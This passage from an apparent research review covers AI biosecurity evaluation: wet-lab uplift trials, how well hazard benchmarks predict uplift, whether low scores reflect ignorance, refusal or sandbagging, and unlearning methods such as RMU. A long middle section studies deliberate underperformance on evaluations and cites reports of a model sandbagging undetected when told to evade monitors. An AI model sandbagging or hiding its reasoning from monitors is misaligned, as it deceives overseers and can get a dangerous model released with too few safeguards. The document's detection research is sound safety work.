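The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus not known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. The middle three form the core of a method for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones. They could try each task as often as they liked within 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

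| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24–2.62 |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | *P* = 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, among people with near-full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | *P* = 0.025 |
| Typical task, estimated afterwards from all five | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74–2.62 |

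The first row shows the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance. Four people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five without it, so the trial gives no sign that AI helped novices complete it.

### What nine completions can show

Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped or hindered. The interval in the first row runs from AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter of normal to AI raising it to more than two and a half times normal. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have been ahead.

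The researchers had planned for far more successes, assuming 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Both predictions for the AI group were far too high, since four successes out of 77 are hard to reconcile with a true rate above about 13%. But the surveyed predictions imply that AI would multiply novices' success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval, so the trial did not refute that estimate of how much AI would help.

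Given the 6.6% completion rate observed in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Such a doubling would raise the completion rate to about 12%. The researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The researchers therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. It estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with about an 85% probability of some benefit. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than the planned comparison. Its most useful result is that an average gain above about 2.6 times per task looks unlikely for these novices and these AI models.

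There are other signs of modest help. People with AI finished the cell culture task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The same people passed through these steps in order, so the results aren't independent, but they suggest that AI helped novices get started. The cell culture result among regular attenders is statistically significant, but it is one of several comparisons and leaves out people who dropped out, which can make the two groups less alike.

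Records of how participants used the models may explain the weak effect. The models wrote good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants with AI submitted their first orders for materials sooner, but they ordered the right ones no more often than participants without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An early version of the study at Los Alamos used a ChatGPT model with vision and voice, which repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that their machines did not have.

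### Setting scores beside uplift

The Active Site researchers picked models partly for their high scores on VCT, ProtocolQA and a test of DNA assembly. Zhang and colleagues used several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

Two trials that used largely the same models therefore found very different amounts of help. AI multiplied the odds of a right answer at the computer by about 4.2. In the laboratory, it multiplied the odds of success at cell culture by about 1.8, and the core sequence showed no gain. The comparison is rough because the participants also differed. But a model's benchmark score is the same whichever task it is used for, so the score alone can't explain this gap.

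Even on written tests, a model's score is a poor guide to how well its users do. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI scored only about half as high as the best model on molecular biology questions. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, they scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone.

Psychologists call a test predictively valid if its scores forecast a separate outcome that matters. A hazard benchmark would have predictive validity if models with higher scores gave people more help with harmful tasks. Showing this would require measuring the uplift from several models with widely different scores in the same trial, with the same kind of participants and a control group that has only the internet. Researchers should also check that the hazard score predicts uplift better than a general capability score does, because the two are so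 closely correlated that either might appear to predict it.

Anterola and colleagues come nearest to such data with a table that puts VCT scores next to the results of trials. These are its most informative rows:

| Model | VCT score | Result with human participants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 35% | 1.82 times the score without AI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 38% | 1.97 times the score without AI |
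| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 42% | Slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 52% | "Modest" uplift |

Only the three Claude models went through similar trials. Uplift rose with the first increase in VCT score and seems to have fallen with the second. The rank correlation between score and uplift is 0.5 if Opus 4.6 helped more than Opus 4, and −0.5 if it helped less. Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence, because three models fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

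The same table also pairs GPT-4o's VCT score with RAND's finding of no significant uplift. That pairing can't be right, because RAND used models from the summer of 2023 and the table dates GPT-4o to August 2024.

Reflection's trial adds two models that one team tested in the same way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores of 52% for Beam and 50.5% for Kimi K3 on VCT's text questions, and their scores on the pathogen test were just as close. Yet the average plan was far better with Kimi K3. One participant accounts for most of that difference. Any real difference might come from refusals, since Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's dangerous requests and Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. It might also come from Kimi K3's stronger biology, since it scored about ten points higher on both general molecular biology and World-Class Biology. Two models are too few to separate these explanations.

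No one appears to have published benchmark scores and measured uplift for enough of the same models to show whether one predicts the other. Even if it measured uplift perfectly, a study would need about 14 models to have a good chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.7. The Active Site trial took 153 people and eight weeks and still couldn't measure the effect of one group of models precisely. Marshall and colleagues note that uplift trials are expensive, slow and ethically constrained, so they can't replace tests of the models themselves.

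Developers' testing and reporting practices make the problem worse. Epoch AI reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight companies in June 2025. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published none that it could find, though xAI has since begun to report some results. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These companies often described their other evaluations in so little detail that Epoch AI largely had to take their word for them.

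Developers also rarely test each other's models. Anthropic's acquisition trial covered Claude Opus 4, for example, and nobody knows how OpenAI's o4-mini, a model of roughly similar ability, would have done in it. If companies shared one trial design, they would produce some of the missing pairs at little extra cost. Computer tasks would be the cheapest to start with, because success on them is common enough for small groups to reveal a difference between models.

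### The case that benchmarks overstate the danger

Peppin and colleagues agree with WMDP's critics that the main barriers lie outside the computer. They cite an estimate that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

The Active Site trial supports this view more strongly than its comparison between groups suggests. Participants had a working laboratory, a materials list that included the right items, and eight paid weeks with no need for secrecy. They did the three core tasks as separate exercises, without having to combine them into one project. Even so, about 94% of them failed to complete all three, with or without AI. A real attacker would face all the obstacles the researchers removed. Virologists cited by Epoch AI say suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without being noticed.

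But one result in the Active Site trial counts against the sceptics. Experts regard cell culture as a craft that people learn from a mentor, because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the novices who had internet videos but no AI succeeded at it, a much higher share than the researchers had expected. At least for that task, the need for tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier than they had thought.

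Epoch AI likewise thinks sceptics may overrate hands-on skill, which virologists don't single out as the main obstacle, and adds that many people already have access to laboratories. The physical barriers may also weaken. Anterola and colleagues describe systems that link AI models to smart glasses and robots to guide laboratory work in real time. Such systems could provide some of the demonstrations that the Active Site novices looked for on YouTube.

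### The case that trials understate it

The novices in the Active Site trial used models from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 14 points higher on VCT than o3 did. If the wrong DNA sequences and materials held participants back, a model that makes fewer such errors might help much more. No laboratory trial with models from 2026 appears to have been published.

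The users may have limited the result as much as the models did. They had only four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Participants could work only during study hours. Epoch AI points out that real attackers could take longer and would be more determined. The Active Site researchers warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

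*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model than novices do, because they can ask it better questions. Junior researchers have already carried out successful gene-editing experiments with help from CRISPR-GPT, an AI system built for that work. A trial of complete beginners would miss this kind of uplift.

Some of the Active Site data are evidence against these objections. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and neither did people who uploaded more images. Prior experience in biology made no clear difference to how much AI helped, although no one had much. These checks covered a single task and had little statistical power, so they weaken but don't refute the argument that participants used the models poorly. Features of the trial such as the ready-made laboratory and the disabled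 safety classifiers could also make AI look more useful than it would be to an attacker.

Any trial that reports an average can also hide a large gain for a few users. Very few people want to cause mass harm, and a model that helps one user in a thousand to succeed could be dangerous even if the other 999 gain nothing. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* therefore includes among its criteria how often users succeed in producing and deploying a weapon. In Reflection's trial, the person who scored 56 may be a fluke or may be the kind of user who matters most, and a group of ten is too small to tell which. A gain confined to one person in a thousand would probably not appear among the 77 people who had AI in the Active Site trial.

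The sceptics have the stronger evidence about ordinary novices using the models of 2025, for whom large average gains in laboratory work are unlikely. That evidence doesn't extend to newer models or to people with some training, and benchmark scores can't substitute for the missing evidence until someone has shown how they relate to uplift. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait for such a study, so Epoch AI's support for precautions without strong evidence of danger is reasonable in the meantime.

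## Does a low score show missing knowledge, refusal or pretence?

A developer who can't wait for an uplift trial may treat a low hazard score as a sign that a model is safe to release. That is reasonable only if the score is low because the model lacks hazardous knowledge. A model that has the knowledge can get the same score by refusing to answer or by sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

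The cause of a low score matters most if the model's safeguards fail. Someone who gets past them gains little if the model lacks dangerous knowledge, but if it scored low by refusing, they gain access to the knowledge it withheld. Sandbagging may be even more dangerous, because the developer doesn't know that the model has knowledge to protect. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that developers could release sandbagging models with too few safeguards.

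### One score, three models

Suppose a model knows 80% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses at the rest. It should score 85%, since a quarter of its guesses will be right. If it refuses half of the questions, picked at random, and the evaluator marks refusals as wrong, its score drops to 42.5%. The first section's formula gives the same score for a model that never refuses but knows only 23% of the answers. A model that knows 80% would also score 42.5% if it deliberately missed just over half of the questions it could answer.

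| Invented model | Answers it knows | Score with refusals marked wrong | Score with refusals left out | Score when forced to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 23% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Refusing | 80% | 42.5% | 85% | 85% |
| Sandbagging | 80% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% |

Leaving out refusals, or forcing the model to choose an option, exposes the refusing model. The sandbagging model still looks ignorant on every measure.

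Real models are more likely to refuse the most dangerous questions, which may be harder or easier for them than the others, so a score that leaves out refusals can be too high or too low. It is safer to report two scores, one with refusals marked wrong and one with them marked right. For the refusing model these are 42.5% and 92.5%, and the score it would get if it refused nothing must lie between them.

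GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% on OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test when refusals counted as wrong and 90.0% when they counted as correct, which means it refused about 27% of the questions. It got about 86% of the rest right, so the lower score probably reflects refusals more than missing knowledge.

### Measuring refusal separately

BioTIER measures refusal rather than ability. Fifteen experts wrote its 542 prompts. Of these, 249 cover the most dangerous topics, which models should refuse to discuss with anyone except vetted biosecurity testers. Another 149 cover research with both peaceful and harmful uses, which models could discuss with verified scientists but should refuse to discuss with the public. Models should answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, although some come close to dangerous topics.

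Marshall and colleagues gave every model each prompt ten times. Three AI models then voted on whether each reply contained the substantive content requested, unless the developer's own filters had already blocked the reply. Correctness did not affect the vote, so DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate of 5.6% shows that the model was willing to answer, but not how much it knew.

BioTIER's scoring doesn't fully separate refusal from ignorance. A reply that gives only general information instead of the specifics requested counts as a refusal, so a model that knows too little to be specific could look cautious. An evaluator needs a separate knowledge test to recognise such a model.

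Counting refusals as wrong answers on a hazard test is most misleading for highly capable models, because the models that know most could lose the most marks. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, refused 41.1% of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, while eight configurations of the larger Opus and Sonnet models refused more than 90%. Marshall and colleagues attribute this to the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic applies to its most capable models.

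Refusal rates also change over time. Between May and July 2026, the rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for Grok 4.20. A hazard score that reflects both refusal and knowledge could rise over such a period even if the model's knowledge had not changed.

### Looking behind a refusal

When a model refuses to answer a multiple-choice question, evaluators can sometimes still get an answer by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the options, as Li and colleagues did for WMDP. If the model gives a 90% probability to the opening of a refusal, 7% to C and 1% each to A, B and D, the evaluators record C as its answer.

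This method requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers don't always give outsiders. It also assumes that refusal training hasn't changed how the model ranks the four letters. And it can't rule out sandbagging, because a sandbagging model may give a wrong letter the highest probability.

Another check is to test a "helpful-only" version of the same model, which doesn't refuse. If it scores much higher than the public version, refusal was lowering the public version's score. If both score low, refusal is an unlikely explanation, which leaves missing knowledge and pretence ("sandbagging").

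*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for Meta's Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The larger models answered more of WMDP's biology questions correctly. The public versions tended to refuse open-ended requests for dangerous biological information, while the versions without safeguards mostly complied. The paper multiplied accuracy by compliance to estimate each model's "effective dangerous capabilities". The gap between the two versions on this measure widened as the models grew.

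Their result suggests that a low score caused by refusals is least reassuring for a large open model, because users can alter the model. However, the multiplication overstates the danger from weak models unless the evaluator first corrects accuracy for guessing.

Evaluators can also compare a model's results on related tasks. If it does well in general virology but scores near chance on hazardous virology, the low score needs explaining. But this comparison, like a hazard score far below what general capability predicts, can't show whether the cause is missing knowledge, refusal or pretence.

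### Scores below chance

A score well below chance suggests that a model knows the answers, because consistently avoiding right answers requires recognising them. Psychologists use the same principle to identify people who fake an impairment.

How low a score must be depends on the number of questions. WMDP's chemistry part has 408, so the standard error of a guesser's score, which measures how far luck typically moves it from 25%, is

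√(0.25 × 0.75 / 408) = 0.021, or 2.1 points.

A score of 20% is more than two standard errors below chance, and pure guessing would produce a score that low only about once in a hundred tests. An evaluator who tests many models needs a stricter limit, because among 50 models that all guess, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will score 20% or less.

The evaluator also has to leave out refusals. If refusals count as wrong, a model that refuses half of a set of four-option questions and guesses at the rest will score about 12.5%. This is far below the 25% expected from chance, but it isn't evidence that the model knows any of the answers.

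A score at or above chance doesn't rule out sandbagging. Suppose that a model knows a fraction *k* of the answers, deliberately misses a fraction *m* of those, and guesses at the rest. Its expected score is

*s* = *k*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *k*) / 4.

This is below 25% only if *m* is greater than three quarters, whatever the value of *k*. The test therefore detects sandbagging only when a model deliberately misses more than three quarters of the questions it could answer. The sandbagging model in the table above misses just over half of them, so it would pass.

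Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the test on three small open models. Each model answered 500 general academic questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so chance was 10%. When Cacioli told the models to underperform, none scored below chance in any subject, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction and kept the same answer on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject.

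Those two models were still able to avoid right answers. When Cacioli explicitly asked them for the least likely option, they scored below chance in nearly every subject, in one case 2.4%. They evidently didn't take an instruction to do badly to mean that they should find the right answer and avoid it.

The third model, Llama-3-8B, did follow the instruction, but it did so by favouring the middle options. Its accuracy in economics dropped from 49.2% to 30.0%. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) confirmed this preference by rotating the options. The model chose E about half the time both before and after the rotation, although the text beside that letter had changed. It got 72.1% right when the correct answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

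That 4.3% is below the 10% chance level, but it reflects a preference for certain letters rather than an effort to avoid correct answers. A low score can mislead in the same way if a test's correct answers are unevenly spread across the letters. Evaluators can guard against this by rotating the options before applying the below-chance test.

Cacioli proposes using such letter preferences as a warning sign. On a scale where 1 means that a model uses all ten letters equally often, Llama-3-8B fell from 0.97 to 0.68 when it sandbagged. The evidence comes from one small model, and nobody knows how often the sign would produce false alarms. Cacioli also expects it to work less well on more sophisticated models. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends using such checks to screen for validity before interpreting a score, as psychologists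 do with some personality tests.

### Improbable patterns of answers

The pattern of a model's right and wrong answers can look suspicious even when the total doesn't. Most models that pass hard questions also pass easy ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, whose work on combining benchmarks the third section described, built a test on this regularity. They estimated the probability that a model passes each question as

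*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A person-fit statistic then measures how improbable a model's whole set of answers is for a model of its ability.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing an easy question and a 20% chance of passing a hard one. The probability that it passes only the easy one is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the probability that it passes only the hard one is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Both patterns give one mark out of two, but the second is 36 times less likely. If a model often fails easy questions while passing hard ones over a long test, this suggests that something other than ability influenced its answers.

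Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran the test on 196 harmful requests from HarmBench, each of which a model passes by refusing. They told the models to be as cautious as possible because they were being evaluated, so the models were pretending to be safer than usual, not less knowledgeable. In some runs the instruction applied to every request, and in others the models changed their behaviour on only some requests.

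| Behaviour | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Extra caution on selected requests | 80–100%, depending on the version of the experiment |
| Extra caution on every request | 35% |
| Ordinary models (false alarms) | 10%, fixed in advance |

The test misses most uniformly cautious models, because they look like ordinary models with stricter refusals. Comparing a model with its own earlier results works better for these models. A 40-question version of that comparison caught 84% of the uniformly cautious runs, and the two tests together caught at least 94% of each kind of run. But the comparison works only if the model behaved normally in its first test.

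The figures are imprecise because each version of the experiment had only 10 or 11 runs. Eight detections in ten runs are compatible with a true detection rate from about 44% to 97%. The 10% false-alarm rate would also make most flags wrong if sandbagging were rare. If 10 models in 1,000 sandbagged selectively and the test caught nine of them, it would also flag 99 of the other 990, so only one in twelve flagged models would be sandbagging.

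Nobody has shown that the method works on hazard tests such as WMDP. In principle it could, because a model that deliberately missed easy questions on one topic would produce an improbable pattern. But a model whose developer had removed its knowledge of that topic would produce a similar pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested only models that followed an instruction, and they caution that a model trained to evade detection could be harder to catch.

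### Do models sandbag without instructions?

Cacioli reports that van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that leading models can underperform on questions about dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. A model can therefore have a low hazard score and a high general score without having lost any knowledge.

There is less evidence that models sandbag of their own accord. Cacioli cites 2024 work by Meinke and colleagues in which some leading models strategically underperformed as part of what the researchers called scheming. Taylor and colleagues point out that these scenarios were crafted. Such experiments show that models can sandbag, but not how often they would do so on a real hazard test.

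A model can also score too low without any intent to deceive, either its own or its developer's. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge could teach a model to hide it. They also suggest that training a model not to refuse openly might teach it to give poor answers instead.

Developers look for sandbagging partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. The sample came from two partly trained versions, as well as the final version and a helpful-only version. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety document, Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its reasoning.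 The commentary argues that this could stop being true just when the danger becomes serious.

Results from September 2026 strengthen that objection. In December 2025, Taylor and colleagues still thought that basic monitoring would probably catch current models if they sandbagged. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra could sandbag undetected when pushed to evade OpenAI's monitors. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules overall.

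Astra's result means that a clean chain of thought is now weak evidence that a model tried its best. OpenAI makes a related point in the model's system card, warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. It adds that readers should consider evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

### Detecting sandbagging and removing it

Taylor and colleagues describe a trial in which evaluators tried to detect sandbagging. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed under certain conditions. The other had 160 person-hours to identify which models were sandbagging by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity.

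The evaluators classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones, partly because their odd habits looked suspicious. In a second phase, the evaluators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, but they still classified only two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

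Probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better than transcripts but also raised false alarms. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes vary from model to model and often fail on kinds of deception they weren't trained on. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that would use a model's scores over a series of evaluations to tell sandbagging from incompetence. The test needs no access to the model's internals, but Cacioli notes that nobody has yet tried it on real data.

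Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Each sandbagging model performed at its full ability after the evaluators trained it on a single correct demonstration of the test task. Demonstrations of other tasks didn't have this effect. Some of the harmless models also improved, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

This ambiguity matters less for measuring hazard than for accusing a model of pretence. A hazard evaluator wants to know how much dangerous knowledge the model has, whatever the reason for its low score. One demonstration can teach a model the format of a test but not the answers to a thousand specialised biology questions, so a large rise in score would mean that the model already had most of the knowledge. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models this way for now as part of elicitation,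 which means drawing out a model's full ability.

A score that stays low after this training is better evidence of missing knowledge than a low score on an ordinary test, but it isn't proof. The two sandbagging models came from the same base model and underperformed because the researchers had taught them to. Training might not raise the score of a model that sandbagged without having been taught to. The tasks also had clear right answers, and sandbagging may be harder to detect in open-ended work such as planning an experiment.

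## How much general ability is lost when hazardous knowledge is removed?

Hazardous knowledge may also be missing because a developer removed it through unlearning. Unlearning can bring a hazard score down to chance, but so can general damage to the model, since a model with scrambled weights would guess at every WMDP question. A lower score therefore counts as selective removal only if the model keeps its other abilities. Unlearning researchers check this with a forget set, which contains texts or questions whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains those whose content it should keep.

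### The method published with WMDP

Li and colleagues published WMDP together with an unlearning method, which the ICML version of the paper calls RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). Another version of the paper, which uses the larger set of 4,157 questions, describes a variant called CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning). Both methods change a model's activations, the lists of numbers its layers compute for each token. CUT pushes the activations for hazardous text in a direction derived from keywords such as "malware analysis", while RMU uses a random direction.

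The formulas here are RMU's. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the original model, choose one layer, and train the other copy to reduce two losses. The first is

forget loss = average of ‖*M*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*t*) − *c***u**‖² over the tokens *t* of hazardous texts,

where *M*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*t*) is the new model's activation for token *t*, **u** is a fixed random direction of length 1, and *c* sets how far along it the activations should go. Training drives them towards large, meaningless values that the later layers can't easily process. Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, show that this lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so it gives wrong or nonsensical answers.

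The second loss protects everything else:

retain loss = average of ‖*M*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*t*) − *M*ₒₗd(*t*)‖² over the tokens *t* of harmless texts

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss.

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, **u** were (0.6, 0.8) and *c* were 10. A hazardous token with the activation (1, 2) would have the target (6, 8) and a forget loss of 5² + 6² = 61. If training also moved a harmless token from (2, 1) to (2.5, 1), the retain loss would be 0.25, which would add 25 to the total loss if *α* were 100 and 250 if it were 1,000. A high *α* limits changes to activations on harmless text but may leave more hazardous knowledge in place. The right value depends on the model. For CUT, Li and colleagues chose 5,000 for Zephyr-7B and 7 for Yi-34B.

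The forget texts in biology were research papers behind the WMDP questions, and those in cybersecurity were passages on offensive techniques from the code-sharing site GitHub. Training did not use the WMDP questions because the aim was to remove a whole area of knowledge. The retain texts were Wikipedia articles. The researchers had collected general biology papers and material on ordinary computing for this purpose, but RMU worked better with texts that were very different from the hazardous ones, because similar texts could teach the model what it was supposed to forget. The drawback is that the Wikipedia articles did little to help RMU separate ordinary biology from hazardous biology.

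### The first results

The CUT copy compares the method with three older methods. LLMU trains a model to assign a low probability to hazardous text and to answer hazardous prompts with irrelevant replies. SCRUB trains a duplicate of the original model so that its outputs differ from the original's on hazardous text and match them on other text. SSD finds the parameters that matter most for hazardous text and weakens them. The table also includes MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10.

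| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, untreated | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 59.5 | 38.2 | 45.2 | 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 43.4 | 37.3 | 51.9 | 1.43 |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, untreated | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

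The first section's correction for guessing also works for MMLU, because MMLU and WMDP both have four options per question. CUT reduced Zephyr's corrected score from 54.0% to 5.7% on WMDP's hazardous biology questions, and from 44.7% to 42.7% on MMLU. The next table shows what share of its corrected score each model lost.

| Model and method | Hazardous biology lost | Hazardous cybersecurity lost | General knowledge lost |
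|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 15% | 26% | 40% |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 55% | 31% | 20% |
| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 25% | 50% | 51% |
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 89% | All | 4% |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 88% | 80% | 8% |

LLMU and SSD removed a larger share of general knowledge than of hazardous biology, which is the opposite of what unlearning should do. The comparison probably makes CUT look somewhat better than it is, because SCRUB and SSD came from research on image classifiers and Li and colleagues had to adapt them.

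The LLMU results also show why one test of retained ability isn't enough. After LLMU was applied, the model got the lowest possible mark for conversation but kept 85% of its hazardous biology knowledge and 60% of its general knowledge. The multiple-choice tests only compare the probabilities the model assigns to four answer letters, so a model that can't write a sensible reply can still do fairly well on them.

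The RMU results, on the smaller ICML question set, are similar. Zephyr's score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% in biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% in cybersecurity, but only from 58.1% to 57.1% on MMLU. Yi-34B lost two points on MMLU, about half as much as with CUT, while its biology score fell by nearly the same amount as with CUT. Mixtral 8x7B's score fell from 74.8% to 34.0% in biology and from 68.2% to 67.1% on MMLU.

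### The trade-off curve

Each result above is one of many that the same method could have produced. For CUT, Li and colleagues varied the layer, the value of *α* and the length of training, from 10 to 1,000 updates. Each combination produces a model whose WMDP and MMLU scores can be plotted as one point on a graph. The best points form a trade-off curve, along which general knowledge tends to fall as the hazard score approaches chance. The ideal result would be a WMDP score at chance and an unchanged MMLU score.

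When the two scores are combined into one number, models at different points on this graph can get the same result. If an evaluator subtracts the WMDP score from the MMLU score, a model with 58% on MMLU and 45% on WMDP gets 13, and so does one with 38% and 25%. The first model has kept most of its hazardous knowledge, while the second has lost much of its general knowledge.

Applied to the CUT copy's results, with WMDP as the average of the biology and cybersecurity scores, this formula gives 29.9 for CUT, 11.6 for SCRUB, about −3 for SSD and about −4 for LLMU. A model that guessed at every question would get 0 and rank above both SSD and LLMU, although it would know nothing. Changing the weights would not solve this problem, because some reduction in hazard would still make up for some loss of general knowledge.

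Evaluators learn more by comparing methods on one score while holding the other fixed. If two methods both lower the WMDP score to 30%, the better one leaves MMLU higher. Evaluators can repeat the comparison at several WMDP scores, since one method may be better for partial removal and another for near-complete removal.

### Damage hidden by the average

Most of MMLU's 57 subjects are unrelated to weapons or hacking. If each subject counted equally, a 30-point drop in one would lower the overall score by only about half a point. The CUT copy's results by subject show how much damage is not visible in the overall score.

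| MMLU subject | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after CUT | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after CUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College computer science | 50.0 | 47.0 | 67.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer security | 63.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 46.0 |
| All subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Zephyr's virology score, corrected for guessing, fell from 37% to zero, although the questions are introductory and its college biology score hardly changed. In computer security, Yi-34B's corrected score fell from 79% to 28%. MMLU has only 100 questions on that subject, so the size of Zephyr's 13-point fall is somewhat uncertain, but Yi's fall, which was 38 points before the correction, is too large to be due to chance.

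RMU also greatly reduced performance in virology and computer security, and Li and colleagues say that it "unlearns too much". Some overlap between these subjects and WMDP is unavoidable, so removing the hazardous knowledge may require losing some of this ability. But a model that scores at chance in introductory virology will often get harmless questions wrong, such as a medical student's question about how a common virus spreads.

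In an experiment on harmless subjects, Li and colleagues used RMU to remove knowledge of international and professional law from Zephyr while trying to preserve everything else, including jurisprudence, the theory of law. Accuracy on the two targeted subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Accuracy on jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, a loss of about three quarters of the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing. The overall MMLU score, which includes the targeted subjects, dropped by only 4.1 points.

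The damage depends on the subject. When the researchers removed knowledge of economics, the score in econometrics, a related subject, fell from 45.6% to 41.2%. When they removed physics, the mathematics score fell from 34.6% to 29.2%. A developer can't assume that a method precise in one field will be precise in another.

### Why Li and colleagues didn't unlearn chemistry

WMDP measures knowledge of hazardous chemistry, but neither RMU nor CUT is used to remove it. Li and colleagues were unsure whether removing it would reduce risk enough to justify the loss of general ability. Their questions on chemical weapons draw on synthesis, purification and the properties of compounds, which chemists and chemistry students also need to understand. If removing knowledge of hazardous biology can wipe out what a model knows about introductory virology, removing knowledge of hazardous chemistry could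 do similar damage in a larger field.

The chemistry score is also a rough check on precision, because the removal did not target chemistry. With CUT, it fell from 44.2% to 40.5% for Zephyr and from 54.4% to 50.2% for Yi. These falls are small and could be partly chance, since the chemistry part has only about 400 questions. SSD lowered Zephyr's chemistry score by 8.3 points, which fits its heavy damage to general knowledge.

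Li and colleagues think biology is the best candidate for unlearning because some of its hazardous knowledge is useful mainly for attacks. For example, a model can probably lose its knowledge of the history of biological weapons programmes without becoming worse at vaccine research. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use most of the same knowledge. But the virology results show that the methods of 2024 were not precise enough to take full advantage of that difference.

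### Harder retain tests

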